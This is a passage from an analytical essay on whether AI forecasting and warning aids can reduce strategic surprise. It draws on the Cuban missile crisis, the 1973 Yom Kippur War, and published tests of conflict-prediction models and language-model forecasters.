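Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the estimate, gave his explanation in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). Observers in Cuba had supplied more than a thousand items of information in the six months to 14 October. Investigators later found eight that might have related to strategic missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made the analysts stop and reconsider, but none had arrived by 19 September.

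Without direct evidence, the analysts looked to earlier crises, in which the Soviets had acted cautiously. They also reasoned that Americans were furious about having a communist government in Cuba, that Moscow must know this, and that missiles would therefore provoke the American invasion Moscow wanted to prevent. Putting them there would have been a blunder, and Kent wrote that the analysts "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

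Besides relying on precedent, the analysts assumed that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, saw the risks as they did. A later CIA review, *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), found no sign in Kent's article that anyone had tested this assumption. Khrushchev had calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. More precedents would not have corrected the analysts' error, but asking directly what Khrushchev believed might have.

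CIA director John McCone reached the right answer and argued with his own agency by cable from his honeymoon in France. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, McCone thought that such costly air defences made little sense unless the Soviets meant to hide something behind them, such as ballistic missiles. His deputy replied that the estimators had considered this and found other explanations more reasonable. The day after they issued the estimate, McCone objected that a missile base would give Moscow bargaining power everywhere else, and that Moscow might take unexpected risks to get it.

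McCone's colleagues had reasons to discount him. The Soviet Union had already sent the SA-2 to other client states, so its arrival in Cuba had an innocent explanation. McCone had first raised the possibility of missiles on 10 August, before the SA-2 sites were discovered, which suggests that his suspicion did not depend on them. According to Holland, he also damaged his credibility that month by proposing a fake attack on the American base at Guantánamo to justify overthrowing Castro. An official who expects the worst of an adversary will sometimes be right, and in September 1962 nobody could be sure whether McCone's suspicion came from insight or habit.

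### Which of these limits are specific to machines?

McCone also used the past, and his argument with the estimators was partly about which precedents mattered. They looked at Soviet behaviour, while he looked at what his own country had done near Soviet borders. On 16 September, in a message the State Department later published as *Telegram 23209* (1962), he recalled seeing American Thor missiles in Britain and Jupiter missiles in Italy. These helped him imagine how the Soviets might package a missile unit to be ready a few hours after they cleared a site.

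That weakens Brenner's claim that learning from history handicaps machines in particular. People also have only the past to learn from, and Smith describes a "paradox of expertise", in which specialists are poorly placed to recognise a radical change in their field. A model trained only on Soviet military moves would probably repeat the estimators' error. A language model also trained on accounts of the Thor and Jupiter deployments has the information needed to make McCone's comparison, though it may not make it.

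Brenner's point about contingency is sound but does not fit the Cuban case. Kent distinguished facts that somebody knows but we do not, such as the number of Soviet bombers, from matters that nobody can know because nobody has yet decided them. Khrushchev had decided on the missiles months before the estimate. Their deployment was a secret that a spy or a camera could in principle uncover, and aids that help with collection can help with such secrets. Neither an aid nor a person can find a decision that an adversary has not yet made.

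The other limits, rival estimates and closed-minded leaders, also predate AI. In Kent's day the CIA and the Air Force could not agree on how many Bison bombers the Soviet Union had in service, and Betts wrote mainly about the second problem.

Copies of a model tend to share its errors, which may be the one limit peculiar to machines. Two agencies that buy the same model will tend to get the same answer for the same reason, and each may take the other's result as independent confirmation. This would produce the false consensus that Brenner fears. Shared training and fashion can have the same effect on people, but they rarely make their errors identical, because analysts who have read the same files can still differ in what their lives have taught them.

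On balance, Brenner shows that surprise will continue, but this does not rule out aids making it rarer. He agrees that extra hours and days of warning are valuable. The SCSP and CETaS report concedes that scarce data and individual decisions are obstacles. The two sides differ mostly over how far research could reduce these obstacles, and in particular over whether the report's "standard model of conflict" is possible.

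Kent's career gives some reason to doubt that. He believed that intelligence analysts with enough information should be able to make shrewd guesses about what any country would do in any circumstances. As Scoblic (2018) recounts in *Beacon and Warning*, his office foresaw the launch of Sputnik but not the Berlin Wall or Khrushchev's removal from power, and so many of its judgements were vague that nobody could score its record properly. Scoblic saw the same overconfidence in the enthusiasm for AI. He also argued that imagination belongs to humans, and that a state which hands more of its thinking to machines will lose some of its imagination. That claim is weaker now in one respect, because language models produce alternative explanations on request. It is still unclear whether analysts who can ask for ten hypotheses will stop thinking of their own.

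### Complacency and beliefs built into software

Scoblic's worry leads to the stronger view that a state may be easier to surprise with the aids than without them. One argument for this view is that the aids breed complacency. An aid works well on ordinary days, so leaders rely on it and pay less attention to other sources, and an adversary then finds a way around it. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), a study of the October 2023 attack, describes leaders so confident in advanced technology that they overlook how a determined adversary could get past it with far less sophisticated means. The media scholar Eva Berger argues more bluntly in a Ynet opinion piece, *Israel's failure in October stems from reliance on technology*, that technology which watches our surroundings relieves us of the need to watch them ourselves.

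Something similar happened with aerial photographs in 1962. Kent recalled that they had repeatedly "made fools of ground observers" by showing that their reports were wrong, so officials had a reason to trust the photographs over the people. In September the administration was citing pictures from the restricted flights to rebut its critics, and prominent columnists were calling the surveillance of Cuba "elaborate" or "total". Then Arthur Lundahl, who ran the centre that interpreted the photographs, had his staff map what the flights had covered. The map showed that large parts of Cuba had not been photographed since late August, and Lundahl said that McCone nearly came out of his chair.

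Human sources helped to correct the mistake. Keeley (2022) credits accumulating reports from people in Cuba with prompting the flight of 14 October. Holland thinks the literature has made this process look smoother than it was, and gives more weight to McCone's fight to lift the restrictions. On either account, the absence of missiles from the photographs meant little unless someone knew where the aircraft had flown. Similarly, the absence of an alert from a decision aid means little unless its users know what data it covered.

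An aid can still improve warning even if it makes the staff complacent. Suppose a warning staff would catch half of all attacks by itself, an aid would catch 40 per cent, and their misses are independent. Together they would catch 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 70 per cent. If the staff relaxed so much that they caught only 10 per cent, the combined figure would fall to 46 per cent, slightly worse than having no aid. If the aid caught 60 per cent, however, it and the relaxed staff would together catch 64 per cent, which is still an improvement. But if an adversary designs an attack that the aid cannot detect, only the staff can catch it, and their chance of doing so has fallen from 50 per cent to 10. The complacency argument therefore depends on how far human attention falls and how easily an adversary can get around the aid.

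The examples from Israel and Cuba do not supply those quantities. They mostly concern sensors, barriers and cameras rather than machine-learned systems, and they have no comparison group. People can also trust a machine too little. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a life cycle in which users first expect too much of a technology and later, as it improves, may go through a "trust gap" in which they expect too little. A government in such a gap would avoid complacency but also ignore good alerts.

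A related argument is that software can make a prior conception harder to challenge. Before developers can train a classifier, someone has to choose its categories and label the examples. In September 1962 the press distinguished clearly between defensive and offensive preparations in Cuba, but in his cable of 16 September McCone questioned whether anyone could be sure of the distinction. A classifier with those two categories would have labelled the SA-2s defensive. The label would be correct, since SA-2s shoot down aircraft, but it would hide the important possibility that they were there to protect something else.

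Users may also have trouble finding the assumption behind a score. The Cuba estimate included written reasons, so McCone could attack its premise the next day. If a model had returned only a three per cent probability of missiles, he would have had less to argue with.

But software is easier to change than an institution's beliefs. Kent's office would not normally reopen an estimate merely to raise "probably" to "almost certainly", because analysts would have had to revise estimates almost daily. A model can update its score every hour, and its developers can change a label and rerun the analysis to see whether the answer changes. Beliefs built into software are dangerous mainly when nobody outside the development team can see the labels or nobody has the job of questioning them.

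### Alarms that leaders act on too soon

The second version of the stronger view concerns the opposite error. Dennis Phua, a strategic studies student at a Singapore university, argues in RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (June 2026) that AI may produce warnings faster than leaders can understand them. An aid can flag unusual activity in seconds, but leaders still need time to work out what the activity means, consult allies and consider how their response will look.

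Phua's example is China's exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office. Governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not tell whether Beijing was sending a political signal, applying pressure or preparing for war. AI did not cause that uncertainty, but the concern is that faster alerts will push governments to respond before they have resolved it.

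Leaders may well act on an alert even if they think an attack is unlikely, because raising readiness or moving some ships often takes less confidence than concluding that an attack is coming. The adversary may mistake the ship movements for preparations to attack and make preparations of its own, which the aid then detects. Each side's precautions reinforce the other's fears. The result could be an attack that neither government had planned when the first alert sounded, and the alert would have helped cause the surprise it was meant to prevent.

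In Cuba, such an alarm could have done harm even though the suspicion behind it was right. When McCone raised the possibility of missiles on 10 August, none had yet reached San Cristóbal, and some officials in Washington wanted an excuse to invade the island. Kent gave a similar reason for his office's refusal to write "worst case" estimates. He thought an audience that kept hearing the worst would either stop listening or be frightened into a drastically wrong decision.

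Phua mentions two alarms. In 1983 Soviet warning systems indicated an incoming attack, and in 1995 Russian leaders had to judge whether a Norwegian rocket was a threat. Moscow did not launch a counterattack in either case. Phua says these episodes do not show that AI will cause similar crises. They show that time to reassess can matter and that people used it well. The KGB's RYAN model of the 1980s is a closer parallel to a decision aid. It rated Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength, and Soviet officials read low scores as a sign of vulnerability to a first strike.

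The argument is still mostly a chain of plausible steps, and precautions do not always lead to escalation. Phua accepts that faster warning can strengthen deterrence and that delay is sometimes the greater danger. The practical proposal is to match the response to how well leaders understand the warning. Before acting, leaders would ask whether others can see the response, whether it can be reversed, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their later options. Putting more analysts on a problem raises none of these concerns, while moving a fleet is immediately visible. These questions are just as useful when the warning comes from a person, but aids make them more urgent if alerts arrive faster and in greater numbers.

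The complacency and alarm arguments can both be true of the same government at different times, although leaders trust the absence of alerts in the first and the alerts themselves in the second. A state that has overreacted to several false alarms may raise its threshold for alarm and then be reassured when the aid issues no alerts.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views differ on six points that evidence could test. No writer covers all six, so some entries in the table extend a writer's argument to points the writer has not discussed.

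| Point | The aids will help | Surprise will remain | The aids will add to surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting of novelty | With enough data, models will notice unusual preparations that people dismiss | Models and people will both underrate a move without precedent | Models will underrate it, and their low scores will persuade people to stop looking |
| Deception | An adversary will find it harder to fool many sources at once | An adversary will still manage to hide or fake the decisive evidence | An adversary will learn what the aid treats as normal and plan around it |
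| Confirmation of beliefs | Aids will suggest explanations that analysts had ruled out | Leaders will accept the outputs that suit them | Aids will return their users' beliefs with added authority |
| Disbelief by leaders | Earlier warnings with better evidence will persuade more leaders | Leaders will dismiss accurate warnings from any source | A quiet aid will give leaders a reason to dismiss warnings from people |
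| False alarms | Better models will reduce false alarms and misses together | Catching more of the rare attacks will still mean many false alarms | Leaders will act visibly on false alarms, and adversaries will respond |
| Whether tests can tell | Past cases and scored forecasts will show which aids work | Tests can measure short-term skill, but not readiness for the next surprise | Tests of a model alone will miss the harm, which arises when people use it |

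## Do models trained on the past discount a signal without precedent?

Brenner expects a system trained on historical data to predict that an adversary will not do what it has never done. For example, if a country has mobilised near its neighbour's border 200 times and never attacked, such a system might predict that the next mobilisation will also be quiet. But a forecaster who knows only this record should not put the chance of an attack at zero, because 200 quiet mobilisations do not prove that the next one will be quiet.

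One standard answer is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the probability that it happens next time at (s + 1) / (n + 2). With no attacks in 200 mobilisations, that is (0 + 1) / (200 + 2), or about 0.5 per cent. The rule assumes that every possible rate of attack was equally plausible before the first mobilisation. It also treats all mobilisations as alike, which is a bigger problem. The latest one may include field hospitals and stocks of blood, which only four of the earlier 200 had, but the formula still gives 0.5 per cent because it depends only on the number of past mobilisations and attacks.

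Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can take the blood into account. At four in 200, roughly 2 per cent of harmless mobilisations include such supplies. Suppose that 40 per cent of real preparations for an attack include them. The probability of an attack is then (0.005 × 0.4) / (0.005 × 0.4 + 0.995 × 0.02), or about 9 per cent, well above the 1 per cent threshold at which an alert is worthwhile if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

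The hard part is estimating the 40 per cent. This country has never attacked, so the figure can't come from its own record. Somebody has to derive it from other countries' wars or from what an invading army needs, and a model trained only on data from this border can't do either.

### How little a rare attack affects a model's score

Developers train a forecasting model by adjusting it to reduce its average error on past examples. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

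Suppose the 201st mobilisation turns out to be an attack. The table compares three ways of forecasting all 201. The last column shows the logarithmic penalty, another common measure, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

| Forecasts | Total squared error | Total logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% every time | 0.995 | 6.3 |
| 0% every time | 1.000 | Infinite |
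| 10% for ten ominous mobilisations, including the attack, and 0% for the rest | 0.900 | 3.3 |

The third set of forecasts would be by far the most useful to a warning staff, because it narrows 201 mobilisations to ten. Yet its squared error is only about a tenth lower. If the same model also makes 10,000 forecasts about other things, with an average squared error of 0.1, its total squared error is about 1,000, and the improvement on the mobilisations is about 0.01 per cent of that total. Training that minimises the total will do very little to capture that improvement.

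Absolute error is worse, because a model that minimises it learns to forecast zero for anything less likely than not, which includes nearly every surprise attack. If the true probability of an event is p and the forecast is q, the expected absolute error is p + q(1 − 2p), which is smallest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half.

None of this is inevitable in machine learning. The logarithmic penalty clearly separates the three forecasters, and developers can also give rare attacks more weight in training. But they have to choose to add that weight, and it will usually bring more false alarms.

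The problem also makes it hard to compare finished models. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) forecast monthly deaths from conflicts involving a state for each of 13,110 squares of Africa and the Middle East. In an average month fewer than 0.4 per cent of the squares had any deaths, so a program that always forecast peace would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Their models beat benchmarks based on conflict history by such small margins that the team ran a simulation to test whether the margins were meaningful. They concluded that the small differences in score probably reflected sizeable differences in quality.

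### What an anomaly detector can and cannot add

An anomaly detector, such as the one in NATO's SINBAD pilot, does not need a record of attacks. It will flag an unusually crowded airfield even if nobody has ever launched an attack from there.

The detector supplies only one figure in the Bayesian calculation, the 2 per cent rate at which harmless activity looks like this. It does not estimate how often preparations for an attack look like this, or how likely an attack was to begin with. An air show, or a storm that diverts aircraft from other bases, could produce the same alert. The detector also registers only changes in what it measures. If it counts aircraft, it will miss crews loading live weapons while the squadron stays the same size. An adversary can also gradually change what the detector treats as normal.

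So the detector overcomes the first obstacle but leaves the second to a person. The analyst who receives the alert also remembers 200 mobilisations that came to nothing, and may discount the signal just as a frequency-based model would. An alert is still better than never seeing the signal, provided it reaches someone with time to ask what would explain it.

### Conflict models and wars that have not started

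As the comparisons with VIEWS suggested, much of the skill of conflict-risk models comes from the persistence of violence. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, tested this on monthly deaths in about 50 countries. They trained three random forests, which are models that average the results of many decision trees. The first used only deaths in each of the previous six months and the total for the previous year. The second added standard country data, including income per head, type of government, population and ethnic divisions. The third used the country data without the monthly deaths.

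Chadefaux and Schincariol trained each model on data up to the end of 2017, then had it forecast each month of 2018 using data up to the previous month. They retrained the models every year until 2024. They measured the average absolute error on a logarithmic scale so that a few very bloody months would not dominate the average.

| Information used | Average error | Compared with past violence only |
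|---|---|---|
| Past violence only | 0.572 | – |
| Past violence and country facts | 0.571 | 0.2% lower |
| Country facts without monthly deaths | 0.742 | 30% higher |

The 0.2 per cent improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the third model's most important input was the previous year's death toll. Results were similar for forecasts three and six months ahead.

Chadefaux and Schincariol argue that last month's deaths carry much of the information about next month's because attacks provoke retaliation, armies need time to resupply, and fighting comes in bursts. Income and type of government change too slowly to indicate when fighting will start or stop. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) describes a more complex model that beat VIEWS at forecasts of one to twelve months. The paper likewise attributes most short-range accuracy to the persistence of violence and its spread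 to neighbouring areas.

For strategic warning, though, the most important detail of the experiment is that it included only countries with conflict deaths in at least 50 months. Chadefaux and Schincariol say their finding may not extend to a first war in a peaceful country, where past deaths provide no signal. They also argue, correctly, that a model based on recent events adjusts faster than others once a change begins. That helps with planning after a war has started, but it doesn't provide warning of the outbreak.

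The gap between continuing and new wars also appears in other work. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* covers Colombia and Indonesia, which have unusually rich local data, with two decades of detailed records of violence and hundreds of annual risk factors. The models reliably identified places that stayed violent but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations a year ahead. Mittermaier and colleagues describe the field similarly, saying that systems are much better at predicting where violence is likely than when it will break out.

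Information about a country's climate and government seems to add little to conflict forecasts that already use its history of violence. In *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026) used data from 2012 to 2019 to forecast violence between communities in West Africa in 2020. Information about climate and government improved the forecasts only when the history of violence was left out. When it was included, the models differed by less than repeated runs of the same model often did. This is probably because past violence already reflects the effects of drought or bad government. Where those pressures are building for the first time, there is no such record to reveal them.

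A model that relies on slow-moving conditions has a different weakness, because the conditions that precede trouble can change. In 2010 the Political Instability Task Force, a group of scholars funded by the CIA, published a model that rated partial democracies with factional politics as the states most at risk. The Arab uprisings began that December and spread through autocracies such as Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria. The model was based on the kinds of government that had tended to fail in earlier decades, but the next wave of failures came mostly from another kind. Mittermaier and colleagues list such shifts among the reasons forecasts are uncertain.

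Most of this research concerns civil wars and insurgencies. Strategic surprise more often involves an attack by one state on another, which is rarer and even harder to learn from. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling? (2016)* cites a study from 2000 in which a conventional statistical model predicted none of the conflicts between states, and a neural network, a more flexible kind of model, predicted only 17 per cent.

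News reports might contain signs of a change before any deaths occur. Croicu and von der Maase (2025), in *From newswire to nexus*, trained language models on agency reports about pairs of armed opponents, such as a government and a rebel group, to forecast whether the fighting between them would escalate, ease or stay level. These models performed better than models based on conflict history. They argue that history-based models cannot detect an escalation until it shows in the data, and that VIEWS still struggles with new conflicts despite combining several approaches. But they tested their method on the 25 pairs that the news covered most in the second half of 2021. All of these pairs were already in conflict, so the result is encouraging for forecasting escalation but provides almost no evidence about forecasting a first attack.

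### Why a language model might escape, and why it might not

A language model's training text at least covers other wars, including Pearl Harbor, the 1973 war and many invasions that began as exercises. It also includes military manuals that explain what field hospitals are for. The model could use this material to estimate the missing 40 per cent, much as McCone drew on American missiles in Europe to think about Cuba. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future (2025)* expresses the hope that language-model forecasters will eventually "come up with possibilities that humans miss".

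There are also reasons to expect the old problem to return. News archives contain many more crises that passed than crises that led to war, and commentators often explain in detail why the latest one will pass too. If developers train the model to forecast by rewarding a good average score on thousands of questions, they restore the incentive to play down rare events. A model can also explain fluently why this mobilisation is different and still give a probability close to the usual one, but warning depends on the probability changing when the evidence does.

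Early tests were discouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for monthly forecasts from 2020 to 2024 for Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran. Each forecast predicted escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace, and estimated the number of deaths. One condition relied only on what the model had learned in training, while the other added a summary of the previous three months' news, measures of its tone, and recent death counts.

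Relying only on what it had learned in training, GPT-4 seemed to do best when the researchers converted each of its estimated death tolls into one of the four labels. By that method it was right 83 per cent of the time in Somalia and 75 per cent in Iran. But in all five countries, the accuracy, precision and recall are exactly what a program would get by giving the same label every month. Recall, for example, averages 25 per cent where there were four labels, because such a program catches every case of one label and none of the other three. Nemkova and colleagues take the accuracy in Somalia and Iran as a sign that the model had learned useful general patterns. It may have learned what was normal for each country, but these scores are no evidence that it could tell when a month would be different.

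The news made little consistent difference. It nearly halved the average error in estimated deaths for Iran, from 176 to 97, but increased it for Somalia. The biggest reported improvement, for Israel, deserves little weight because it seems to come from a copying error. The tables show the same figures for GPT-4 with the news as for LLaMA-2, a weaker model from Meta, without it.

### A language model's "no" in October 2023

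In a later, larger test reported in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B whether deaths in each of 22 countries would exceed 130 per cent of their recent level over the next 30 days. Of the 660 test cases, 132 were escalations. In the main condition, the models received only the country's name and the dates.

Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. In the seven least covered countries, Llama answered "yes" in all 210 cases, although only 53 were escalations. In the four most covered countries (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases and so missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models put countries into categories rather than forecasting conflicts.

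For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 11 features of recent violence, leaving out which country the figures came from. It scored 0.402 overall on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of escalations caught). Llama scored 0.374 and GPT-4o 0.333, the same as a program that always answers "yes". In the heavily covered countries, the regression caught all five escalations with about 22 alerts, 17 of them false.

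This is the clearest published case of a language model missing a famous surprise, but it is limited evidence because the main comparison gave the regression recent figures and the language models none. The regression's inputs described recent deaths and contained nothing about Hamas's plans, so its success in October 2023 was not foresight about the group.

The yes-or-no format also matters. Escalation occurred in five of 120 cases, or about 4 per cent, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster with no further information would put the chance at 4 per cent each time. If it had to answer yes or no, it would answer "no" 120 times. GPT-4o's answers therefore don't show whether it gave escalation a suitably low probability or none at all. A low base rate does not explain Llama's answers in the neglected countries, where escalation happened in about a quarter of the cases, although "no" was still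 usually correct.

The results of a second condition are more concerning. When Nemkova added the number of violent events in each of the previous three months, GPT-4o's overall score fell to 0.168. Among the heavily covered countries, it now caught three of the four escalations in Iran but still missed the one in Israel. The models still had less information than the regression, which also used the number of deaths and more recent data. Even so, extra evidence should not make a forecaster that much worse. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Nemkova did not test models that reason before answering or search for news.

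### The forecasting record in 2026

Newer models do better on general questions. In 2024, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.096 on the ForecastBench benchmark, according to figures collected in *Foresight Arena (2026)*. Lower scores are better. The general public scored 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 alone and 0.122 when it could see a human crowd's forecast.

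Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because some sets are harder, so the more recent results need their own baselines. *ForecastGym (2026)*, published in November, compares five models with a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. The market scored 0.176 (lower is better). With access to search results, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.208, and the others scored between 0.217 and 0.244. GPT-6.1 Sol came out after the questions had resolved, however. Without search, all five models did worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 per cent would score. Most of the five were their makers' cheaper models, so stronger ones may have closed some of the gap. The questions were also not specifically about wars or crises.

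The importance of search is encouraging for decision aids, because an intelligence service can give its model much more to search than public news. It also suggests that these models cannot identify a coming event from general knowledge alone, and that their success depends heavily on which documents they retrieve.

To test what models know without any documents, Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the wording of 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. They compared the results with a base-rate forecaster, which gives every question the same probability, the overall share of "yes" outcomes. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the base-rate forecaster scored 0.216 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. The Claude models were therefore doing only a little more than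 repeating frequencies.

Only 34 of those later questions were about geopolitics, and scores on them vary widely. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 (lower is better), while the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, worse than a small open model from Alibaba. That is too few questions to read much into the scores, because one confident error adds about 0.03 to the average, and four or five could account for the whole difference between the two versions of Opus. Even an evaluation with thousands of questions can include too few about geopolitics to compare models reliably.

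Two other findings matter more for surprise. For every Claude model, the questions that attracted the most betting were harder than the obscure ones among those that resolved after June 2025, but not among those that resolved before 2025. Prominent events are hard to foresee, even though their outcomes are easy to recall once they are in the training data. The models also tended to go wrong on the same questions. The average correlation between their errors rose from 0.42 on the older questions to 0.62 on the newer ones, mainly because of the Claude models. An agency that consults several models about an unusual mobilisation may therefore get much the same cautious estimate from each.

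### Five models on the eve of the Iran war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, examined in detail how models behaved when one war was close, which averages over hundreds of questions cannot show. They gave five models 158 news articles from February 2026 and asked three questions as if it were 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The models had finished training before the war, so they could not have learned its outcome.

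Most of the five models recognised that war was close. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the deployment was too large to be only a signal and that President Trump could not withdraw it without losing credibility. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks, and rated it more likely that Washington would prefer sanctions and diplomacy. On average, the five models' probabilities were 29 percentage points away from what happened. Claude was the closest at 19 points and GPT-5.4 the furthest at 37. The ranking means little, because this measure, the absolute error discussed above, favours bold forecasts that turn out to be right.

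When asked how the crisis was most likely to be resolved, all five models predicted a fairly quick and clean diplomatic settlement and treated the build-up mainly as pressure on Iran. The same articles led to warnings of war when the question was about strikes. An analyst who asked only about resolution on the day before the war would have received a calm, well-argued prediction of a settlement.

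The attack also had a clear precedent in the American bombing of Iran in June 2025, so a model could have predicted another strike by extrapolating from the past year. One of the three questions was whether the announcement of Operation Epic Fury, the American operation, signalled a broader conflict, and that wording is a strong hint that force was coming. There was also no comparison with a build-up that ended peacefully, so nobody can tell whether the models distinguished this crisis from others or would predict war from any large deployment.

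The next day provides better evidence that a model can reason past a precedent. Iran had retaliated weakly in June 2025, and this was in the articles. Once the new strikes had begun, several models produced arguments that the earlier restraint was a poor guide. Claude's reason was that Iran's leaders had already survived one American attack and feared total war less. A frequency-based model cannot produce that kind of argument. But the models did so only after the strikes had started, when it is much easier to accept that the old pattern no longer holds.

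### A low probability can be correct

If a model puts an invasion at 2 per cent and the invasion happens, the forecast may still have been good, because events with that probability should happen about once in 50 times. Systematic dismissal would mean that events the model puts at 2 per cent happen, say, 10 per cent of the time, or that its estimate stays at 2 per cent whatever the evidence.

The Brier score can be split into parts that correspond to these faults. Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases in which the event is common from cases in which it is rare. The third part is the uncertainty in the outcomes, which no forecaster can change. If one mobilisation in 200 leads to an attack, a model that gives every mobilisation a 0.5 per cent chance of attack has perfect reliability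 and no resolution. It is useless for warning because it would raise an alert at every mobilisation if the alert threshold were below 0.5 per cent, and at none if the threshold were higher.

Neither fault is easy to demonstrate when attacks are rare. If a model correctly gives each of 50 separate crises a 1 per cent chance of war, the probability that at least one ends in war is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. A single famous miss is therefore weak evidence that the model discounts warnings too heavily. With 1,000 such forecasts, about ten wars would be expected, and 40 would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low, but no government has 1,000 comparable crises to learn from. Researchers can enlarge the sample by adding questions about elections or interest rates, but a model could be well calibrated on those and still underestimate the risk of invasion.

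Resolution is easier to examine in a single case, because a tester only has to change the evidence and see whether the forecast moves. In tests so far, conflict-risk models are weak where there has been no violence, because their main input is missing. Older language models' forecasts moved little or in the wrong direction. Newer language models can explain why a situation breaks with precedent, and the Iran case suggests that this sometimes affects their forecasts. But no published test has measured this effect across a set of first attacks and comparable false alarms.

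Even if the model weighs a signal correctly, users can miss it when the aid reports only the most likely outcome. Von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, argues that a low but genuine risk of extreme violence may matter more than near-certain minor violence, and built a model that produces a range of possible outcomes for each place instead of one best guess. In the mobilisation example, the stocks of blood raised the probability of an attack from 0.5 to 9 per cent. An aid that reported only whether an attack was "likely" would have shown "no" both times, and its users would not have seen the eighteenfold rise in risk.

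## Can an adversary make preparations for attack look routine to a model?

An adversary partly controls what an anomaly detector learns to treat as normal. An army that holds the same large exercise every year gives its neighbour less reason to treat the next troop movement as a warning. This is conditioning, which means repeating harmless activity until the defender, or its model, treats it as routine. Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973 is the classic case.

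### What Israel thought Egypt needed

On 6 October 1973, Egypt crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai while Syria attacked the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had held since 1967. About 80 per cent of Israel's ground forces were reservists, and its plans assumed at least 48 hours' warning to mobilise them. Israel got about ten hours' warning, according to Bar-Joseph (2009) in *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*.

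The Agranat Commission (1974), the Israeli government's inquiry, put much of the blame on a belief known as "the conception". This held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, above all at the airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Shalom (2024) observes that most discussion of the conception stresses its military side, which is that Egypt's leaders knew Israel was stronger and feared a crushing defeat.

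The belief began with good evidence from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late President Nasser and a spy for Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, Marwan reported that President Anwar Sadat would not attack without long-range bombers and Scud missiles from the Soviet Union.

In October 1972 Sadat changed the plan and told the army to prepare a limited war for a strip of the Sinai about ten kilometres wide, which Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles could cover from the western side of the canal. That war did not require long-range bombers. Marwan reported this change too, but Israeli military intelligence kept to the old conditions. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) recounts that its director, Eli Zeira, watched Egypt's airfields for signs of a sweeping bombing campaign that was no longer in the plan.

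### The exercises and the alert of spring 1973

The Egyptian army held manoeuvres each spring and autumn from 1968 under the code name Tahrir. Copple writes that their goal was to accustom Israel to yearly surges of troops near the canal. But Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* dates the start of the deception plan to 26 October 1972, so the earlier exercises may have been ordinary training that later proved good cover. Whether they were training or deception makes little difference to the defender, because genuine exercises accustom an observer to troop movements just as well as staged ones do.

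In April 1973 Marwan warned that war would begin in mid-May. Israel went on high alert. It formed a new armoured division, moved emergency depots closer to the front and revised its plans for fighting on two fronts, according to *From Maneuvers to War* (2018), a study of the Egyptian deception. Zeira told the cabinet that an attack was very unlikely, and when none came, his standing in the army rose. The Egyptian exercise ended in May, but many artillery units and much of the bridging equipment stayed near the canal.

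Historians disagree about what happened that spring. Ahram Online's *Fifty years on* says Sadat had no intention of starting a war then, while *From Maneuvers to War* leaves the question open. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), which draws on the minutes of Israeli government and general staff meetings, also disputes the Israeli side of the story, arguing that the leadership did not think war was imminent and called up reservists for an Independence Day parade. It says the conception had already collapsed in April, when the arrival of Libyan and Iraqi warplanes in Egypt met its main condition, and that the government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer.

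If that is right, the popular story that a costly false alarm in May taught Israel not to react in October is too simple. The May alarm still had an influence, however. At a meeting on 3 October, Aryeh Shalev, head of research in military intelligence, reminded Prime Minister Golda Meir that his service had been right in May.

### The first week of October

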